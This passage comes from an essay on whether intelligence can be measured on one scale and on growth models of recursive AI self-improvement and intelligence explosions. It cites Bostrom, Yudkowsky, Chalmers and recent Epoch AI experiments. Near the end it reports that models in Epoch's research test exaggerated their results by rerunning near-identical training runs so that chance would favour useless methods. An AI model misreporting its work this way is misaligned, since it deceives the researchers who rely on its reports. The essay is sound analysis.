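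Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But rulers owe most of their power to institutions that get millions of people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, yet having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. This objection applies to informal uses of Legg and Hutter's definition. Their formal measure, universal intelligence, partly avoids it because they put every agent in the same environments, which leaves out advantages such as inheriting an army.

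### A capacity that amplifies itself

Chalmers thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a single scale, as long as some capacity G amplifies itself and a capacity H that people care about increases with it. Hutter summarises the argument in four steps: something like intelligence exists, many mental capacities correlate with it, those capacities might explode, and so intelligence might too. He mostly agrees, but complains that this doesn't tell us what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would be like.

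The proposal avoids most of the problems with weights, since nobody has to compare theorems with conversation. Someone worried about machines that keep improving at AI research can let G be skill at AI research. Kelly's example of squirrels is then irrelevant, and Arrow's theorem is mostly irrelevant too, although research skill itself has many parts.

The argument now depends much more on the correlation between G and H, and correlations can disappear when engineers improve one capacity directly. People who are good at chess tend to do somewhat better than others on tests of reasoning, but engineers built chess programs that beat every human player and couldn't do anything else. Chalmers lists such a failure of correlation among the possible obstacles to an explosion. To rule it out, we would need to know why G and H go together, not just that they do in existing minds.

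Thorstad objects to Chalmers's evidence that G exists. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average human and says that a relatively small difference in design ability led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains will remain proportionate through many rounds of improvement.

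He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that more intelligence brings more design ability. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" doesn't fix the argument. Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and Turing's own design ability may have been far greater than average, in which case a large cause had a large effect.

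I think Thorstad is right about Turing, but better examples now exist. Coding agents help to build their successors, so they have some of the ability that Turing's machines lacked. Researchers can try to measure whether each gain brings a proportionate gain in the next generation, and they don't need to decide what intelligence is to do so.

Thorstad sets a further condition for claims that machine intelligence will grow by many orders of magnitude. The same notion of intelligence has to explain both why more intelligent machines will be proportionately better designers and why machines far above the human level will have the enormous powers people expect. In Chalmers's version, G explains the first and H explains the second, so a fast rise in G is alarming or welcome only to the extent that H rises with it.

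GPT-6.2 Astra may be an early example of a model with much more intelligence than wisdom. Mowshowitz describes its intelligence as very high and its wisdom as very low, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, a difficulty he had thought models no longer had. He calls this mix of high intelligence and low wisdom "a nightmare combination" when AI is close to automating its own research.

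## Models of self-improvement with one ability variable

Chalmers's argument requires only some capacity that amplifies itself. To forecast how fast that capacity would grow, people also need an equation, and most use one with a single ability variable, A, whose current value determines how fast A rises. Such equations are easy to solve, but the shape of the growth curve depends on how we score A.

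### Effort and resistance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom offers a simple model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimisation power" to mean the effort that goes into improving a system, whether it comes from developers or from the system itself. This differs from Yudkowsky's optimisation power, which is measured in bits. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If the effort doubles but improvement also becomes twice as hard, intelligence rises at the same rate as before.

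Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gives no units for these quantities. Benthall still finds the model useful and compares two cases in which the system's contribution to the effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because the system makes the easy discoveries first, growth approaches linear, and Benthall sees no explosion.

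Without units, though, the same machine can fit both cases. Suppose its score doubles every year, from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32, and its effort each year equals its score at the start of that year. It gains 2 points in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third, so effort divided by gain is always 1 and recalcitrance is constant. If the scores are replaced with their base-2 logarithms, they become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The machine then gains one point every year while its effort, still equal to its score, rises from 1 to 2 to 3, so recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Recalcitrance is therefore just the number that makes the equation fit, until somebody measures it separately.

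Benthall has another objection, which doesn't depend on the scale. He treats prediction as part of every kind of intelligence, and a machine could get better at it by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or collecting better data. But no calculation can be more than perfectly accurate, and hardware limits its speed. A machine also has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions except by learning from data. Beyond a certain point it would need better hardware or data, and both depend on the world outside. That seems right, and it is a good reason to include a machine's surroundings in the model. It is a weaker reason to expect slow growth, because AI companies buy chips and collect data all the time.

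### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky asks how much more capable a system becomes when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He begins with a nuclear reactor, though he warns that uranium isn't intelligent and that he isn't arguing by analogy. A neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006.

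He then describes three views of self-improving AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain brings a much smaller one and progress soon stops. In "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already grows exponentially. In an "intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky defends, an AI quickly gets back far more than it invests.

The argument that self-improvement will fizzle out starts from problems that need exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance. Suppose performance is the base-10 logarithm of work. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gets a performance of 3. Adding that 3 to its work raises performance to log 1,003, or 3.0013, and the next round adds less than a millionth of a point. But this calculation adds performance to work as if they had the same unit. If each point of performance made the AI ten times as productive,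 a performance of 3 might be worth another 1,000 units of work. Total work would then rise by 1,000 every round instead of levelling off.

Yudkowsky's case for an explosion also depends on the scale. In a version he calls "incredibly oversimplified", he notes that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. He argues that intelligence therefore doesn't seem to get exponentially harder to improve. But this comparison requires the two gains in intelligence to be of similar size, and we can't tell that from an ordinal scale.

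He admits that the range from fizzle to explosion compresses several dimensions into one. An AI could invest in faster processors, a larger brain or better algorithms. Each has its own returns, and a sensible AI would switch to whichever looked best. He contrasts this with a nuclear reactor, where the uranium doesn't act to speed up the reaction.

### A to the power r

Many recent models use the equation

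dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the rate at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r is how strongly present ability affects progress. If r is 0, present ability has no effect on progress and A rises at a constant rate.

If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate at which it rises. The percentage growth rate is then always the same, so A grows exponentially from its starting value, A₀:

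A = A₀ × *e*^(kt)

If r is 2, doubling A makes it rise four times as fast. To solve this case, we divide both sides by A² and add up the changes since the start:

1/A₀ − 1/A = kt

A = A₀ ÷ (1 − kA₀t)

As t approaches 1/(kA₀), the divisor approaches zero and A goes to infinity. The table shows what happens if A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Years | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
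| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

When r is 2, the first doubling takes six months, the next three months and the one after that about six weeks, much as in the speed-doubling series. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date, which modellers call a singularity. They expect the equation to fit for a while but to stop fitting before that date.

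*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, explains how economists' models of growth lead to this equation. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, technology in his model grows more slowly than exponentially. Recent models of AI change the result by letting A stand for computational efficiency. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.

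Each doubling of efficiency then enlarges the workforce, which speeds up progress, though by less than a factor of two because some researchers duplicate each other's work. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows progress. If the extra researchers speed up percentage growth by a factor of 1.5 and the harder ideas slow it by a factor of 1.3, growth speeds up by about 15 per cent with every doubling, so r is about 1.2 and a singularity follows. If we swap the two factors, r is about 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

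Like speed, efficiency has a true zero. But, as the paper points out, this is a model of a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold gain in efficiency lets the same computers run a thousand copies of a mind instead of one, without making any copy more intelligent. The paper calls the model "something of a lower bound" because the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. To predict how much that would add, we would need a model of intelligence, and so a scale for it.

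### Changing the scale

If A stands for intelligence, rescaling A can change r. For example, if A grows exponentially (r = 1), log A grows at a constant rate (r = 0).

In a more extreme example from Hutter, a chess program improves steadily and plays perfectly at time 1, so its intelligence, I, is 0.5 at time 0.5 and 0.9 at time 0.9. If we score it by 1/(1 − I) instead, it gets 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and goes to infinity at time 1. These are the figures for r = 2 in the table. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because, on that scale, the perfect program is only 1,000 times more intelligent than one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more. But he has to assume that he already knows how far apart the programs are.

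We could straighten any rising curve by scoring each new system with the date it appeared. Scores would then rise by exactly one point a year, whatever the machines were like. A value of r therefore describes the scale as well as the machines, unless we have an independent reason to use that scale.

Rescaling can't change the order of the systems or the dates when they appear. If a program that beats every human appears in March, and one that beats the March program appears in April, both facts are true on every scale. People who disagree about how to measure intelligence can still agree on whether a forecast of such dates came true, but not on whether AI became ten times more intelligent by 2030, as another forecast might predict.

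Some rescalings also preserve singularities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. A and log A are similar, so if one goes to infinity on a certain date, so does the other, and we can use either to look for a singularity. Hutter's two scales aren't similar, because one of them never exceeds 1.

The same thing can happen with ordinary engineering measures. Suppose a machine fails on one task in 100, a later version fails on one in 1,000, and the next never fails. The average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate goes from 99 to 99.9 to 100 per cent. The paper compares this to the singularity at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came only from his choice of coordinates,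 unlike the one at the centre, which remained when they changed coordinates.

METR's time horizon could also go to infinity if an AI could reliably do the kind of task in METR's tests at any length, but the AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Computational efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure of intelligence, since unlimited computing power might not help with work that nobody knows how to mark automatically. The paper therefore advises caution with any measure that can go to infinity while other abilities stay the same.

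### Generation time

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. If A rises at a rate of A × log A, where log is the natural logarithm, then log A grows exponentially. Starting from 2.7, A reaches about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three, but it is finite at every date. This might happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number. Models that use A^r leave out this possibility, because in them all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity.

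This possibility matters much more because AI improves in steps. The generation time is the time from one system to its successor. If every generation takes six months, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount to A. So A can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gains are.

According to the paper, a singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink quickly enough because they add up to 1, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. A singularity also requires the gains to add up to an unlimited total, but they don't have to get larger, so adding one point to A in every generation is enough.

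The paper illustrates this with two systems. In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/*n*^1.01 and adds only 1/*n* to A. A reaches infinity in finite time in the second system but not in the first, because the first system's generation times shrink slightly too slowly.

The first system is far more explosive in practice, even though only the second reaches infinity in finite time. Suppose time is measured in years and both systems start at A = 1. The first system's score has more than 600 digits after just over two years. The second takes nearly ten years to gain ten points. After a century it has gained only about 516, and seven months later it goes to infinity. So even if we can rule out a singularity, we learn little about how much will happen in the next few years. The paper warns that even a tenfold speedup in research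 would fit a decade of progress into each year.

Fermi's reactor shows how much generation time matters over short periods. At 1.0006 new neutrons for each old one, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,160 generations, however long a generation takes. Each doubling took two minutes because the reaction couldn't keep growing without the small share of neutrons that came out late. Yudkowsky notes that if the fast neutrons alone had produced the same average of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times faster.

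AI developers have feedback loops of very different lengths. They can change the software around a model in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months and replacing today's chip-making technology may take decades. The paper predicts that the shortest loops will run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, and that the overall generation time is therefore unlikely to get close to zero. If each generation raised A by the same percentage, growth would speed up while the generations got shorter, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off as A approached some limit.

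The shape of this curve depends on the scale for A, but the generation time does not, because it is the time between two dates. Doubling times do depend on the scale, since doubling A doesn't double log A. The paper suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also says that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from progress over a limited period. For example, monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 looks like the start of a singularity, but if the pattern continued, A would rise about 310-fold in a year and never reach infinity.

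### When one number is enough

In all these equations, a system's future depends only on its present value of A, so two systems with the same A in the same surroundings must grow in the same way from then on. A single number is therefore enough only if equal scores imply equal future growth. We can apply this test even to an ordinal scale, because rescaling leaves equal scores equal. If a measure fails the test, no choice of k or r will make the equations fit.

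One could score machines by multiplying their speed by their quality, where quality is the difficulty of the ideas they can understand. A machine with a speed of 100 and a quality of 1 would then score 100, as would one with a speed of 1 and a quality of 100. If every possible improvement to their designs requires a quality of at least 10, the fast machine cannot find one, however long it searches. If the slow machine finds one improvement a year, and each raises its quality by 10 per cent, it will score 259 after ten years, while the fast machine will still score 100.

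A measure that gave more weight to quality would rank the slow machine higher, which is correct in this case. But if the improvements needed only a quality of 1 and a lot of trial and error, the fast machine would find them 100 times as quickly. The right weights depend on what the next improvement requires, which may change from one generation to the next.

Using the growth rate itself as the score, as Altair did, wouldn't solve the problem, because two machines might both be improving by 10 per cent a year when one is about to run out of ways to improve.

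We can't test the condition with a single series of machines. If each machine scores higher than the last, no two have the same score, so we can always find a formula that links each score to the growth that followed. A growth equation may therefore fit the history of AI perfectly even if A is the wrong variable. To test the condition, we have to compare systems that have similar scores but differ in other ways. One number may work well for models that differ only in size but badly for models that different companies trained by different methods.

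### Equal scores and unequal research

In July 2026 two models from different companies, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had general scores of 60 and 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether the two could do original AI research. Each model got 3,000 hours of processor time, without internet access, to invent a technique that would improve another model after pretraining. Epoch compared the results with a technique humans had recently developed, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced this technique.

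On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. But its method made training much slower, and after allowing for this, Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. So two models with nearly equal scores got different results at a task close to self-improvement. This is only weak evidence against a single number, because it comes from one task, and Sol's gain was small and seems to have come from copying existing methods.

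The models also exaggerated what they had done. Both repeated almost identical training runs, so that chance would sometimes make a useless method look better. As long as people have to check every result an AI reports, the checking adds to the generation time.

Epoch tried the same task on newer models that had probably seen the human technique in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up. Neither fully solved the task. Astra may also be a better researcher than Sol, which complicates the comparison. But Epoch thinks Astra's score came mostly from what it remembered, and a measure of intelligence alone would not account for that.

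In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) separates intelligence from knowledge by comparing systems that start with the same knowledge and computing budget. The system that more often proposes ideas that pass a test counts as more intelligent. In his simulation, a system sometimes recognises the best available idea and otherwise picks one at random. If 10 per cent of ideas work, a system that recognises the best idea 90 per cent of the time picks a working idea on 91 per cent of its tries. One that recognises it 10 per cent of the time succeeds on 19 per cent, so the first system finds working ideas 4.8 times as fast. It can't be more than nine times as fast, however rare working ideas become.

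The time each test takes matters more than this advantage. Even a system that always recognised the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one, though the two simulated settings also differed in other ways. Luuk assumes that a test takes the same time for every system, so his more intelligent systems can't invent quicker tests. This makes testing time limit progress more than it would in a real laboratory. Still, two equally intelligent systems could progress at very different rates if one had to wait longer for its tests.

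### Research labour and computing power

In models where A is efficiency, an explosion also depends on whether more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly firms switch between two inputs when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a lack of the other. If it is 0, the firm needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

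Data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 support opposite conclusions, depending on what research is assumed to need. If it needs computing power of any kind, the estimated elasticity is about 2.6, and a large population of AI researchers could speed up progress without more computers. If it needs experiments almost as large as the biggest current models, the estimate is −0.1, which is within the margin of error of 0, and a shortage of computers would soon limit the AIs' progress. More efficient software might reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but this helps less if experiments have to keep growing along with the largest models.

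Both estimates involve a lot of guesswork. For example, they assume that the ratio of research computing power to training computing power was the same at every company and in every year. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI say that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. If the second estimate is closer to the truth, efficiency fails the test of equal scores in practice, because two companies with equally efficient AIs would progress at different rates if one had ten times as many computers.

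More computing power doesn't always help either. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They had six days and thousands of dollars to spend on models and computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, though they knew an AI had written them, which may have made them harsher. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them too early, and they didn't change course when their own reviews found problems. Both finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent so, like the fast machine with a quality of 1, they needed something other than more resources.

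### One score for research ability

A score for research ability alone might predict self-improvement better than a general score. According to The Decoder, Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's combined benchmark for "Recursive Self-Improvement". Sol led by four points on the general index, but we can't compare the two gaps directly because the scales have different units.

Research ability has many parts too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. But they succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved starting them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. If an improvement needs all three kinds of work, the slowest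 kind may determine how long it takes.

Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AIs automate each one, from 0 to 5. An average of 2.5 could mean that AI does half of the work on every task, or that it does all of the work on half of the tasks and none on the rest. In the second case, a company would gain much more from an AI that was slightly better at the tasks current AIs can't do.

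It is easier to count how much work AIs do than to measure how much it achieves. By September 2026, OpenAI's research staff had agents doing 3.1 working days of effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Research was not necessarily going four times as fast, since some of the agents' work may have been of little use and other parts of the process may have caused delays. METR (2026) points out that estimating how much research done by AIs contributes to progress in AI capabilities also requires estimating the contributions of human researchers and of computing power for training. Capability scores are also only available after a model has been built.
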